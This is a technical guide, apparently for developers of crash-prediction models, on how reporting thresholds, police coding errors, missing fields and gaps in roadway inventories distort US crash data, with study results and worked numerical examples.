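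As repairs get more expensive, a growing share of minor collisions should meet a fixed damage threshold for reporting. Oregon kept its threshold at $1,500 from 2004 until the end of 2017, then raised it to $2,500, mostly because of inflation, according to *New Oregon Law On Vehicle Collisions Raises Damage Threshold* (Bull, 2017). Reported crashes typically drop after such an increase, with no gain in safety, according to the *Highway Safety Manual*.

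A new reporting threshold may sometimes make little difference. Ontario raised its threshold from $2,000 to $5,000 in January 2025, but a police sergeant in the Waterloo region said most collisions his officers attended already met the new one, according to CTV News' *New threshold for reporting collisions in Ontario*.

### Police attendance and the state file

Two places with the same reporting threshold can still produce very different data. NHTSA's *Agency Request for Information; State Property Damage Only (PDO) Data Collection Practices* (2024) describes jurisdictions that have stopped collecting data on property-damage-only crashes to save time or money, and others that no longer send sworn officers to them. NHTSA says the effects on crash data are not well documented or understood.

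Drivers in Fort Collins, Colorado, can report a crash themselves online if nobody was hurt, no public property was damaged and both parties agree, according to The NoCo Herald's *How to report a crash and get records in Fort Collins* (2026). NHTSA has asked states whether they add such reports to the statewide database, and whether they label them. A state that includes them will appear to have more minor crashes than a state that keeps them separate.

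Police may also write a report that never reaches the state. Virginia's damage threshold determines when officers must forward a written report to the Department of Motor Vehicles, according to VPAP's *Report of motor vehicle accident; damage threshold* (2025). A city police department could therefore hold reports on collisions with $2,000 in damage that are missing from the state file. A developer should ask the state agency who files reports on non-injury crashes and which of those reports it receives.

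### North Dakota's missing deer collisions

Before July 2013, drivers in North Dakota had to report any crash that caused at least $1,000 of damage, including collisions with deer. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1123* (2013) then exempted drivers who hit a wild animal and damaged only their own vehicle, whatever the repair cost.

Jørgensen, Cramer and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of crash reporting requirements and how they affect analyses*, compared the state's records before and after the change. Their data covered 30,476 reported collisions with wild animals from 2005 to 2022, more than 95 percent of them with deer. They left 2013 out of the comparison because the rule changed partway through that year. Reported collisions fell 96 percent, from an average of 3,488 a year in 2005–2012 to 133 a year in 2014–2022.

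The researchers describe the new rule as limiting reports to collisions that injured or killed someone, but the bill restricts reporting less than that. Injury and fatal collisions averaged 40 a year over the whole period. If that rate held after 2013, about 70 percent of the remaining records were of collisions without injuries. Some of these may have damaged a second vehicle, and drivers may have reported others without having to.

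Before 2013, collisions clearly varied by season and peaked in the fall. After the rule changed, the difference between seasons was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the small number of records. Sample size may not be the whole explanation, because the 727 injury and fatal collisions showed a clear seasonal difference with even fewer records, although they covered twice as many years. The collisions recorded under the new rule may also vary less by season.

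In each period separately, the time of day when collisions happened varied significantly with the season, as one would expect if deer are most active around dawn and dusk. When the researchers pooled the two periods, the relationship was no longer significant, probably because the drop from thousands of records a year to just over a hundred obscured it. Jørgensen and colleagues advise against using the combined data to decide how to prevent collisions.

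A crash-prediction model trained on the combined data would have the same problem. If the year were an input, the model could learn that the danger from deer almost disappeared in 2013. Without it, predictions would tend towards the overall average of about 1,800 collisions a year, which is far from correct for either period.

When North Dakota raised its general reporting threshold from $1,000 to $4,000 in 2019, the number of reported animal collisions did not change as dramatically. This is only weak evidence that thresholds don't matter, because most animal collisions without injuries were already exempt from reporting by then.

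### The injury share of police-reported crashes

A developer who doesn't know a place's reporting rules can look for signs of them in the data. One simple check is to calculate the share of police-reported crashes that involved an injury. Minor crashes go unreported most often, so a high share suggests that many of them are missing.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives suitable figures for human drivers in four urban areas. The rates below are police-reported crash involvements per million vehicle-miles, excluding freeways, for the years from 2021 to 2024 when driverless cars also operated there.

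| Area | Damage threshold | All crashes | Injury crashes | Other crashes | Injury share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | $300 | 4.63 | 1.33 | 3.30 | 29% |
| Austin | $1,000 | 3.48 | 1.42 | 2.06 | 41% |
| Los Angeles | $1,000 | 4.01 | 1.73 | 2.28 | 43% |
| San Francisco | $1,000 | 2.40 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 53% |

San Francisco and Phoenix have nearly the same rate of injury crashes, but San Francisco's rate of non-injury crashes is about a third of Phoenix's. A model trained on all crashes would therefore estimate that driving is about half as dangerous per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while a model trained on injury crashes would show little difference.

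Arizona's low threshold probably explains part of the gap, but not why San Francisco's share is ten percentage points higher than that of Los Angeles, which is under the same state law. Phoenix's share stayed between 28 and 29 percent for four years and San Francisco's between 51 and 55 percent for three, so the gap between the two cities is unlikely to be due to chance.

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, also states in its release notes that California police data systematically under-report property-damage-only crashes, which makes the state hard to compare with other places (Waymo, 2025). In June 2025 it stopped showing comparisons of police-reported crash rates on its safety website. Waymo has an interest in this argument, because missing human crashes make its own cars look worse by comparison, but the high injury shares in San Francisco and Los Angeles are consistent with the claim.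 Local police in California send reports of injury and fatal crashes to the Highway Patrol, which keeps the state's records. Many reports of minor crashes may stay with local departments, which could explain the under-reporting.

As a rough national comparison, about 28 percent of US police-reported crashes in 2024 injured or killed someone, close to the share in Phoenix. Blincoe and colleagues put the share at 33 percent for 2019, but they had reclassified some crashes that police recorded as injury-free, so their figure is less suitable for comparison with police codes. They estimated that injury crashes were 23 percent of all crashes, including unreported ones, so under-reporting raised the national injury share among reported crashes by about ten percentage points.

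To repeat the check, a developer should use the same years, road types and definition of an injury for every place, and calculate the share for each police department as well as each state. The developer should also note whether the data count crashes or involvements. Teoh and colleagues count each driver involved, so a two-car collision counts twice in their data but once in the national figures.

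Differences in how officers code injuries can also distort the result. For an earlier edition of their report, Blincoe and colleagues tried to add up injuries from state files but found that the states' practices differed too much to give a reliable total. Definitions of injury levels overlapped, and jurisdictions differed in their use of the "unknown" code and in whether officers had to follow up with hospitals. A department that codes every stiff neck as C will have a higher injury share than one that doesn't, even if both record every crash. Repeating the calculation without code C shows how much this difference affects the result.

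### The frequency–severity problem

A high injury share can also be genuine. San Francisco is dense, and many people walk there. A car that hits a pedestrian is much more likely to injure someone than a car that hits another car's bumper.

Crash counts alone cannot show which explanation is right. Ezra Hauer points out in *The frequency-severity indeterminacy* (2006) that because severe crashes are more likely to be reported, a place with more reported crashes may have more crashes or the same number of worse ones. The table shows three invented cities where police record 20 percent of minor crashes and 80 percent of severe ones.

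| City | Actual minor | Actual severe | Recorded minor | Recorded severe | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| B | 600 | 400 | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| C | 1,100 | 275 | 220 | 220 | 440 |

City B has as many crashes as City A, but they are more severe. City C has the same mix of crashes as City A, but more of them. Cities B and C both end up with 440 records.

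Splitting the records by severity distinguishes B from C only if the analyst knows that the same reporting rates apply in both cities. If the rates can differ, the 120 minor crashes recorded in B could be 20 percent of 600 or 10 percent of 1,200. The injury share is ambiguous for the same reason, since San Francisco's figures would fit a city with few minor crashes or one with many that never reach the state file.

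Hauer describes how differences in reporting have misled researchers. Older drivers are more easily hurt and trucks do more damage, so their crashes are more likely to be reported. Researchers have seen that both are over-represented in reported crashes and tried to explain why they crash so often. A model trained on police data could overestimate the crash risk of both groups for the same reason.

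### Rule changes, borders and outside counts

Crash counts alone can't show whether a difference comes from danger or from reporting. That takes outside information, and the date of a change in reporting rules is often the easiest to get. A new reporting rule doesn't make roads safer on the day it takes effect, so if recorded property-damage-only crashes drop suddenly then while injury crashes continue as before, the likely cause is reporting. For this check, NHTSA has asked states for crash counts at each KABCO severity level for five years before and after a threshold change. Virginia and Wyoming will be useful test cases once enough data are available.

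Counts can also rise suddenly. Schmid (2026) reports in *Hit-And-Run Reports Soar In Las Vegas Thanks To A State Traffic Law* that hit-and-run investigations in Las Vegas surged after a 2025 state law extended enforcement to private property. New software or sampling methods can have a similar effect. NHTSA's national injury estimates rose in 2016, when CRSS replaced an older sample, and Blincoe and colleagues attribute the rise to the new system rather than to more injuries. Kansas launched a new statewide crash-reporting system in 2026, according to the Salina Post's *KDOT, KHP announce new statewide standard for crash reporting* (2026), so analysts should check the state's data for a similar break.

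Developers can make a similar comparison at state borders, where the reporting rule changes but traffic and terrain usually change little within a few miles. On a road from Kentucky into Virginia, the reporting threshold rises from $500 to $3,000. If reported minor crashes per mile drop sharply at the border and injury crashes do not, the model should not treat the Virginia side as safer. The developer also has to check that the speed limit and the road stay the same, because states maintain their roads differently. The same comparison works at the boundary between two police departments.

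A developer can also test a trained model on data from another jurisdiction. Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, trained models to pick out animal collisions among 4.9 million crash records from Colorado, Utah, Iowa and Illinois. When they applied a model to another state, it still ranked the records well, but its predicted probabilities no longer matched how often animal collisions occurred. Differing definitions may be part of the reason, since the Iowa and Illinois data include some domestic animals. If a road-level model ranks roads sensibly in a new state but predicts more crashes than were recorded on nearly all of them, a lower reporting rate is one possible cause.

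Finally, a developer can compare police counts with a source that the reporting rules don't affect, such as insurance claims or emergency calls. The second source doesn't have to be complete, because the developer only needs to see whether the ratio of police reports to claims or calls varies between places or years. In NHTSA's telephone survey, of the vehicles in property-damage-only crashes that people reported to an insurer, about 74 percent were also reported to the police. A county with a much lower ratio than its neighbors probably has a reporting problem. However, claims data may give the policyholder's address instead of the crash location, and the share of drivers with insurance also varies.

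Road crews' carcass counts can also help show whether reporting of animal collisions differs between places and years. Bello and colleagues cite figures from Montana, where the transportation department counted 60,858 carcasses in a decade and the highway patrol recorded 23,718 collisions, or about 2.6 carcasses per recorded collision. If North Dakota's crews had collected a steady number of carcasses throughout, the ratio there would have risen about 26-fold after 2013, and an analyst could have noticed the change without knowing about the bill.

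## Checking what the crash report records and leaves out

Even when a crash reaches the police data, its record can mislead a model. The form may have no field for something that mattered, or the officer may leave a field blank or fill it in wrongly. A developer should check every column for each of these problems separately. If the field does not exist, the information has to come from another source. If the field is blank, the developer must not treat it as a "no". Wrong entries look like correct ones, so finding them takes outside evidence.

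Blank fields in crash reports are easy to mishandle. For their cost estimates, Blincoe and colleagues followed NHTSA's practice of counting nonfatal crashes with unknown speed status as not speed-related. For deaths with unknown status, they assumed the same speed-related share as in cases where the status was known. They report speeding in 28 percent of deaths but only 11 percent of minor injuries, and some of that gap may come from the difference in method.

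Deleting incomplete rows can also distort the data. In 2019, driver distraction was unknown or unreported in about 13 percent of fatal crashes and 4 percent of nonfatal ones, possibly because police cannot interview drivers who have died. Deleting those rows would remove fatal crashes at about three times the rate of nonfatal ones.

A sensible first step is to count the blanks, "unknown" codes and positive entries in each field by year, police department and severity, since these counts can reveal changes in recording. *Unlocking Insights Addressing Alcohol Inference Mismatch through Database-Narrative Alignment* (Bhagat, Kandiboina and colleagues, 2025) reports that crashes recorded as alcohol-related in Iowa rose from 2,087 in 2021 to 3,470 in 2022, although total crashes fell. The whole increase came from crashes with no injury or only a possible one, while the number with serious or fatal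 injuries fell. This looks more like a change in how people filled in the field than a surge in drunk driving.

### Injury severity

Some of NHTSA's older investigations recorded both a police injury code (KABCO) and a medical rating (MAIS) for the same person. Blincoe and colleagues used them to compare the two scales for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Each row of the table covers the people who received the same police code.

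| Police code | Uninjured | Minor injury | Moderate injury | Serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O (no injury) | 73.7% | 23.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| C (possible injury) | 10.6% | 74.0% | 11.9% | 3.6% |
| B (non-incapacitating) | 2.2% | 74.6% | 16.9% | 6.4% |
| A (incapacitating) | 0.6% | 32.0% | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| Severity unknown | 2.5% | 67.9% | 21.7% | 7.9% |

About 26 percent of the people police coded as uninjured were in fact injured, though most only slightly. Of those coded as incapacitated, 32 percent had only minor injuries.

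A model of serious injuries is typically trained to predict code A, the usual US definition of a serious injury. Suppose police in a city give 100 of these road users an A, 300 a B and 300 a C. At the table's rates, 66 of the 700 have injuries that are medically serious or worse, but 30 of them are coded B or C. The model would classify those 30 as less badly hurt, and would classify 64 people with lesser injuries as serious cases.

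The table uses data from 1982–86. NHTSA has newer comparisons for people in cars and trucks, based on investigations from 2017–2019, but those investigations do not show how the two scales relate for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. NHTSA decided against using the newer occupant figures for these groups because vehicles now protect their occupants much better, while people outside them are as vulnerable as before.

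That is a reasonable choice for a national cost estimate, but the percentages may have changed, because the wording of code A and the medical scale are both different now. Blincoe and colleagues cite a finding that one revision of the scale changed the severity score for roughly a quarter of injury codes. The table is good evidence that police codes are often wrong, but a developer should not use it to convert codes in a current dataset. That conversion requires a recent sample of linked police and hospital records from the same state.

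Errors in severity codes also vary with the circumstances of the crash, so a larger dataset does not average them out. For example, an ambulance may take the injured person away before the officer arrives. Seat belts prevent many visible injuries, such as cuts from hitting the windshield, but can leave bruising across the torso that is harder to see. If officers miss more of the injuries to people wearing belts, a model trained on their codes will overestimate how well belts protect people.

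### Phones, alcohol, speed and sleep

Officers rarely see a crash happen. To find out what a driver was doing beforehand, they depend on witnesses, physical evidence and the driver, who may have good reason not to say.

In *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports*, Cox, Teoh and MacInnis (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) measured how much phone use police miss. They used data from Cambridge Mobile Telematics, whose software runs inside safe-driving apps and detects both crashes and phone use. They linked nearly 17,000 of these crashes to police reports from four states between 2021 and 2024.

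IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) reports that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes. Police had recorded phone use in less than 1 percent. The study also gives the counts by type of use.

| Type of phone use | Two-vehicle crashes: phone data | Two-vehicle crashes: police | Single-vehicle crashes: phone data | Single-vehicle crashes: police |
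|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held call | 19 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Hands-free call | 87 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tapping, swiping or handling | 590 | 17 | 49 | 3 |
| Screen unlocked, phone not touched | 534 | 15 | 52 | 5 |
| Total | 1,230 | 39 | 107 | 9 |

IIHS says police reports undercount phone use by a factor of at least 7, which is about the ratio for single-vehicle crashes when only the last 10 seconds before impact count. For two-vehicle crashes, counting the last 30 seconds, the ratio is about 32. It is still 29 after leaving out cases where an unlocked screen may only have been showing a map that the driver never looked at.

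Everyone in the sample had volunteered for a program that monitors their driving. They may well use their phones less than other drivers, so 7 to 8 percent is not an estimate for all crashes. The comparison with police reports is more reliable because both sources cover the same crashes. If anything, it understates how much phone use police reports miss, because police could record phone use by either driver in a two-vehicle crash, while the phone data covered both drivers only if both used one of the apps.

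Some of the links may be wrong, because the researchers accepted any police report within 15 minutes and one mile. Wrong links might help explain why the two sources agreed on the type of phone use in only three crashes. They would not explain the low police totals, since police seldom record phone use in any crash. By NHTSA's figures, about 1 percent of the people injured in 2019 were in crashes where police recorded phone use.

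The study does not show that phones caused these crashes. To estimate how much phone use raises the risk of a crash, a developer would also need to know how often the same drivers used their phones when they did not crash.

The size of the gap depends on what researchers count as distraction. Blincoe and colleagues cite in-depth crash investigations that found distraction 2.5 times as often as police did. They also cite an in-car camera study in which drivers were visibly distracted in 68 percent of 905 crashes, compared with 15 percent in national police data. Some of the distraction seen on camera may not have contributed to the crash.

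For alcohol, Blincoe and colleagues rely on a study that linked 550,933 driver records from seven states to hospital records and used capture–recapture to estimate how many of the drivers had been drinking. Police had identified 32 percent of drinking drivers in nonfatal crashes overall and 48 percent in injury crashes, so the share in crashes without injuries must have been below 32 percent. Even if drinking were equally common in both groups, police data would show it at least 1.5 times as often in injury crashes. A severity model trained on these data could then associate alcohol with injury only because police identified drinking more often in injury crashes.

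Police do not always identify drinking drivers more reliably in worse crashes, though. In the same study, they identified 47 percent of those treated in an emergency room and sent home, but 39 percent of those admitted to hospital. Ambulances may have taken the more badly hurt drivers away before an officer could assess them.

Speed records seem to contain errors in both directions. *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites a blind review of officers' written narratives for crashes that police had designated as speeding-related. Only about half of the narratives described speeding. Officers' numerical speed estimates may be more accurate. In Incheon, South Korea, Chung and Chang compared police records of 206 crashes with data from in-car recorders and found an average speed error of 9 km/h, with 90 percent of estimates within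 20 km/h. A developer may therefore do better with the estimated speed than with the speeding checkbox, if the state keeps both.

A driver who dozed off may not remember it, and a roadside test cannot detect sleepiness afterwards. Rafe and Das cite a study that used a proxy definition of a sleep-related crash and found nearly three times as many drivers as police reports did. A proxy may include some drivers who were awake, so the true gap could be smaller. They also cite evidence that police, when checked against crash investigators' findings, correctly recorded most people who wore a seat belt but also recorded many unbelted people as belted.

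### Location and time

Ohio requires coordinates on every crash report, while Florida and Texas make them optional. In *A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Framework for Intelligent Geospatial Data Validation and Correction*, Skaug and Nojoumian (2025) tested 5,000 Ohio reports and concluded that 1,027 (20.5 percent) needed a location correction. The share was 17.7 percent for fatal crashes and between 20 and 23 percent for the other severity levels, but the difference was not statistically significant.

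The test checked whether different parts of a report agreed about where the crash happened. A report earned points as follows:

- 0.7 if the coordinates from the police and from the state transportation department were within 50 meters of each other
- 0.2 if the coordinates were in the right county
- 0.5 if a language model found that the officer's narrative and diagram matched
- 0.5 if the coordinates were within 800 meters of the junction, milepost or address given in the report

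Any report with less than 1 point needed correction. Skaug and Nojoumian chose the points by judgment and had no known crash locations to test them against, so 20 percent is the share of reports that failed a consistency check, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. A report with two matching sets of coordinates in the right county scores only 0.9, so it fails if the diagram is unclear and the software cannot find the junction. Another report can pass even though its coordinates are several hundred meters from the crash.

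Other studies suggest the Ohio figure is plausible. Skaug and Nojoumian cite an error rate of about 25 percent for high-income countries and a database of 8,550 crashes, 33.5 percent of which had inaccurate location details.

Shorter road segments make a model's predictions look more precise, but they also make a location error more likely to put a crash on the wrong segment. In the Incheon comparison, police locations were off by 85 meters on average. If the whole error lay along the road, it would move about one crash in ten to a neighboring segment when segments are half a mile long, and about two in five when they are 200 meters long.

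Crash times recorded by police in Incheon were off by 29 minutes on average. An error of that size could put nearly half of all crashes in the wrong hour. A short-term risk model would then match those crashes with the wrong traffic data and perhaps the wrong weather. The comparison is small and dates from 2010–2011, so a developer should repeat it locally, for example with the times of 911 calls.

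Road-level models usually leave out crashes without coordinates. According to Rafe and Das, nearly 9 percent of Texas crashes from 2017 to 2025 had a narrative but no coordinates. Of these crashes and a smaller group with no usable narrative, 0.17 percent were fatal, compared with 0.64 percent of the rest. Leaving them out makes crashes look more severe on average than they are.

Even with correct coordinates, it can be hard to tell whether a crash happened at an intersection. Bhagat, Shihab and Wood (2025), in *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives*, studied whether this was recorded correctly for Iowa's 2019 crashes. They judged 23.4 percent of the narratives ambiguous, often because the officer wrote a phrase like "near the intersection". When experts classified ambiguous narratives, they agreed only 58 percent of the time. If experts often disagree, a developer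 should not expect officers to fill in the intersection field consistently.

### Missing context and the federal guideline

Some of the most useful information about a crash has no field on the form, or only a crude one.

Police may record an estimate of the vehicle's speed before impact or tick a speeding box. The vehicle's event data recorder is a better source, because it logs speed and braking in the moments around a crash. New vehicles sold in the European Union have had to carry one since July 2024, but EU rules bar these recorders from storing the location, so their data cannot show which road the vehicle was on.

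A hedge or a parked van may have hidden a cyclist from a driver, but crash reports rarely have a standard field for blocked sightlines. An officer might mention the obstruction in the narrative. A later survey of the road won't record the van, because it will have gone by then.

The work-zone field records whether there were roadworks nearby, but not how the lanes were laid out that day. The field can also be wrong, and researchers have used the reports' narratives to find work-zone crashes that it missed.

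An officer cannot tell by looking at a damaged car whether driver-assistance features such as lane-keeping or automatic braking were on. The driver may not know either, or may prefer to blame the car. Blincoe and colleagues note that states struggle to update their crash report forms as quickly as in-car technology changes.

The Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC) is the federal guideline for crash report forms. According to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria (MMUCC)*, the latest edition adds a field for the type of device a non-motorist was using, with an option for motorized devices such as e-bikes. Without this field, a developer may be unable to separate e-bike crashes from other bicycle crashes.

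But the guideline is voluntary, and when NHTSA measured how closely states' crash data matched it in 2018 and 2020, it found a national alignment of less than 50 percent. Those measurements predate the 2024 edition, so they do not show how many states have adopted its new fields. A developer should check the state's own form for each year of data rather than assume that the state collects every item in the guideline.

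The 2024 edition also dropped items that states were supposed to derive from other databases. It recommends linking the crash record to those databases instead, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Has Updated Model Minimum Uniform Crash Criteria* (2024). Linking spares officers some work and should avoid copying errors, but a developer who receives only the crash file may get fewer columns than before.

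### Reading the officer's narrative

Most reports include a narrative that may contain details the fields lack. In Iowa, Bhagat and colleagues trained a language model to recognize signs of alcohol in narratives from 371,062 crashes between 2016 and 2022. It found 2,767 crashes in which the narrative suggested alcohol but the alcohol field indicated no alcohol. Adding them would raise the state's count of alcohol-related crashes by 18 percent, if the model classified all of them correctly.

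Such a mismatch can occur even when an officer follows instructions exactly. Rafe and Das point out that Texas tells police to record the results of portable breath tests only in the narrative, which can leave the coded field incomplete.

Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, tested how well six commercial language models could code six crash-record fields from narratives alone. They matched 4,194 narratives of fatal crashes in Arkansas to the state's coded records, and let the models answer "unknown". The table shows the highest agreement with the state's codes that any model reached, alongside the agreement from always choosing the most common code.

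| Field | Best language model | Always the most common code |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Manner of collision | 78.8% | 54.5% |
| Intersection type | 44.3% | 80.2% |
| Work zone | 9.2% | 97.9% |
| Road surface condition | 1.4% | 83.9% |
| Light condition | 0.6% | 55.3% |

The low scores come mostly from "unknown" answers. All six models returned "unknown" on light condition for 99.5 percent of the crashes. When a model did assign a code, it matched the official one 88 to 95 percent of the time. The narratives averaged 35 words, and an officer who has already recorded "daylight" and "dry" in the fields has little reason to repeat them.

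Bharati and colleagues also tested a simple rule that searched for words such as "rear-end" and "pedestrian". It agreed with the official codes 57 percent of the time, compared with 38.5 percent for the best language model, GPT-5.5 High. Part of the rule's advantage came from defaults, such as assuming no work zone unless the narrative mentioned one. The two scored nearly the same on Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, with 0.264 for the rule and 0.275 for GPT-5.5 High. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

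The setup may have worsened the language models' results, because the researchers uploaded a whole year of narratives at a time to ordinary chat interfaces, gave no examples and ran each file only once. Still, a developer should try a keyword rule before paying for anything more complex.

Agreement with the coded field is also a poor test of how well software reads a crash narrative, because the field may be wrong. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) compared software readings of Texas crash narratives with 2,416 human judgments of the same narratives. Agreement with the coded fields understated how accurately the software had read the narratives by a median of 0.26 on the kappa scale. The software also flagged too many cases until the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match the human judgments.

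A hand-checked sample can correct this kind of error in a statewide count. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected share = machine share in all narratives + (human share − machine share) in the sample

Suppose software reads a million narratives and flags phone use in 2.4 percent. People then read a random 1,000 of them. The software had flagged 24 of these, and the readers confirm 20 and find no others. The software therefore overstates the share in the sample by 0.4 percentage points, and subtracting this from 2.4 percent gives a corrected statewide share of 2.0 percent. The 1,000 hand-read narratives alone would give the same estimate, but with a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points. Including the software's results reduces the standard error to about 0.20, because only the four disagreements add much uncertainty.

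Rafe and Das applied a more complex version to about 5 million Texas crashes from 2017 to 2025 in their study of uncoded crash factors. One model, Jev, estimated the probability that each of about 230,000 narratives mentioned a given factor. They adjusted those probabilities using human judgments of 400 narratives. A second model used the coded fields of every crash to help extend the results to the whole state.

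Officers mentioned phone use in the narratives of an estimated 15,074 injury or fatal crashes, with a 95 percent interval of 13,037 to 18,186, while the coded field recorded 7,340. Officers also mentioned medical episodes, such as seizures, in the narratives of 28,345 crashes, compared with 16,193 in the coded field. As a check, people coded a separate sample of 600 narratives, and the results agreed with all fifteen of the study's estimates within the margin of error.

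Coded fields are sometimes more complete than narratives. The fields recorded unbelted occupants in 57,657 injury or fatal crashes, but narratives mentioned them in only about 9,600. A developer who replaced the fields with machine-read narratives would lose most of these cases, so it is better to keep both and record the source of each value.

The result of the hand check also depends on who does it. Two specialists in crash data agreed on 98 percent of the judgments they shared, but a careful reader with no crash background found the factors only 59 percent as often as they did. Using that reader's labels alone would have cut the estimate for alcohol from about 70,000 crashes to fewer than 12,000. Rafe and Das calculate that adding human judgments would improve their estimates much more than having the software read every remaining narrative.

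The corrected figures are estimates of what officers wrote, which may be far less than what happened. Jev flagged phone use in about 1 percent of a random sample of 150,000 Texas narratives, while Cox and colleagues found it before 7 to 8 percent of crashes. The two groups of drivers differ, but the gap suggests that most phone use is missing from both the narratives and the coded fields.

Better reading software cannot recover details that the report leaves out. Suppose two drivers each run into the car in front, one while texting and the other while watching the road, and both tell the officer that traffic stopped suddenly. If the officer writes the same account for both, neither a person nor a program can tell from the text which driver was texting.

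Software could still use other columns, such as the driver's age and the type of collision, to guess whether the driver was using a phone. But the guess adds no new evidence to a crash-prediction model that already has those columns. And if the software were trained on phone use that police recorded, it would mostly find crashes like those, rather than the ones in which the driver put the phone away before the officer arrived.

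## Checking the roadway inventory and the traffic counts

Errors in the roadway inventory distort a model's inputs, whereas errors in crash reports mostly distort the outcomes it is trained to predict. If the inventory doesn't record curves, a model cannot learn that sharp bends are dangerous. If a traffic figure is too low, it can make a busy road look dangerous. Testing the model on held-out crashes may not reveal either problem, because the developer usually joins those crashes to the same inventory.

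### What US law requires

*Model Inventory of Roadway Elements 2.1* (Hamilton, Richey and colleagues, 2024), the federal list of recommended roadway data known as MIRE, describes 202 elements, from the number of lanes to the type of crosswalk. Federal law requires states to collect only 37 of them, and it requires all 37 only on paved roads that are not classed as local. The table counts the elements in the three lists in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Highway Safety Improvement Program* (2016).

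| Type of road | Required elements | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Paved, non-local | 37 | Segments (18), intersections (8), interchanges and ramps (11) |
| Paved, local | 9 | Segments only |
| Unpaved | 5 | Segments only |

"Local" here refers to a road's function, not its owner, so a residential street is local but a main road that a county owns is not.

Of the nine elements listed for local roads, only surface type, number of through lanes and average daily traffic describe the road and its use. The other six identify the segment, its start and end points, its functional class, its owner and whether it is rural or urban. A model limited to these elements could not distinguish a local junction with a stop sign from one with a traffic light. States don't have to collect traffic volumes for unpaved roads, so a developer may have no way to calculate exposure there.

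The law also sets no detailed standards for how states collect these data, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Model Inventory of Roadway Elements (MIRE) Fundamental Data Elements (FDE)* (2024). On most roads, states need only four categories for surface type: asphalt, concrete, other paved and unpaved.

States had until September 30, 2026, to get access to complete data for all public roads. They could collect the data themselves or have an agreement to receive them regularly from another source. There is no specific penalty for missing the deadline. The Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Safety Improvement Program* (2024) proposed that states submit the data after that date, but the agency's *Highway Safety Improvement Program; Withdrawal* (2025) dropped the proposal. Seven weeks before the deadline, the regulation still had the same date and did not require states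 to submit the data.

This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which states met the deadline. FHWA asks states to describe their progress in annual safety reports, but those are due by August 31, so the first reports after the deadline are not due until 2027. A developer who needs to know sooner has to ask the state or examine its inventory.

Earlier figures suggest that local roads are the main problem. In a survey from about 2018, published by the National Academies, 23 of 44 transportation departments said they had the required data for all state-owned roads. Only 11 said they had the data for all other public roads, and 10 had it for less than 20 percent of them. Those 10 included Florida, Pennsylvania and Utah, which all reported complete data for state-owned roads. Even on non-local roads, only 21 departments recorded the type of traffic control at intersections.

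The Federal Highway Administration's *MIRE and MIRE FDE Technical Assistance* (2022) gives more recent scores for how closely the database definitions used by the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico match the federal ones. The number scoring above 85 percent rose from 6 in the first assessment in 2020 to 13 in the 2022 update. Some of the rise may come from better paperwork, because the update used newer documents from the states. The scores don't measure how many roads have data, so a state could score 100 percent with a mostly empty database.

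For each field and class of road, a developer should calculate the share of miles that have a value and the share of crashes that happened on those miles. A column with no missing values can still be nearly useless if it is filled with defaults, which is probably the case when every residential street in a county is listed with two lanes and 400 vehicles a day.

### What is missing for people on foot and on bicycles

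None of the three required lists includes crosswalks, sidewalks, bicycle lanes, street lighting, parking or speed limits. MIRE's recommended elements include bicycle lanes, marked crosswalks, pedestrian signals and posted speed limits, so some states will have them. Cities may also keep their own records, but a model that relies on one city's crosswalk data may not work in another town.

The required lists also leave out counts of people walking and cycling. Without them, a model can account for how much people drive on a street but not how much they walk or cycle there. Suppose two streets carry the same motor traffic. On the first, 2,000 people cross each day and drivers injure four of them in a year. On the second, 200 people cross each day and drivers injure two. The first street has twice as many injuries per vehicle, but the second has five times as many per person crossing. A third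 street might have no pedestrian injuries because it is so unpleasant that nobody walks there.

The withdrawn 2024 proposal would have defined safety data to include exposure data for people who walk and cycle. This would have made clear that states needed to collect some counts of walking and cycling, though it would not have produced counts for every street.

A model can still predict pedestrian injuries fairly well without these data, because wide, busy roads near shops tend to have many injuries. A city can use the predictions to help choose where to send an engineer, but not to decide whether to add lighting or a crosswalk, because the model has never had data on either. A developer also can't use a low predicted count as evidence that a street is safe to cross.

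### Traffic volume

Annual average daily traffic is the number of vehicles that use a road in a year, divided by 365. Few roads have a permanent counter, so agencies count vehicles on many others for a short period and adjust the result for the season and the day of the week. For roads that nobody has counted, they estimate the volume from similar roads.

States can use any method to produce the required figures. They must also have the year each figure refers to for non-local roads, but not for local roads. A single column may therefore mix last year's counts, counts from ten years ago and guesses.

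Errors in volume feed directly into the crash rate. Suppose police record four crashes a year on a half-mile segment that carries 10,000 vehicles a day:

4 crashes ÷ 1.825 million vehicle-miles = 2.2 crashes per million vehicle-miles

If the inventory lists 15,000 vehicles a day when the true figure is 10,000, dividing the same four crashes by 2.74 million vehicle-miles gives a rate of 1.5 crashes per million vehicle-miles. The correct rate is 2.2, so the error makes the road look about a third safer than it is.

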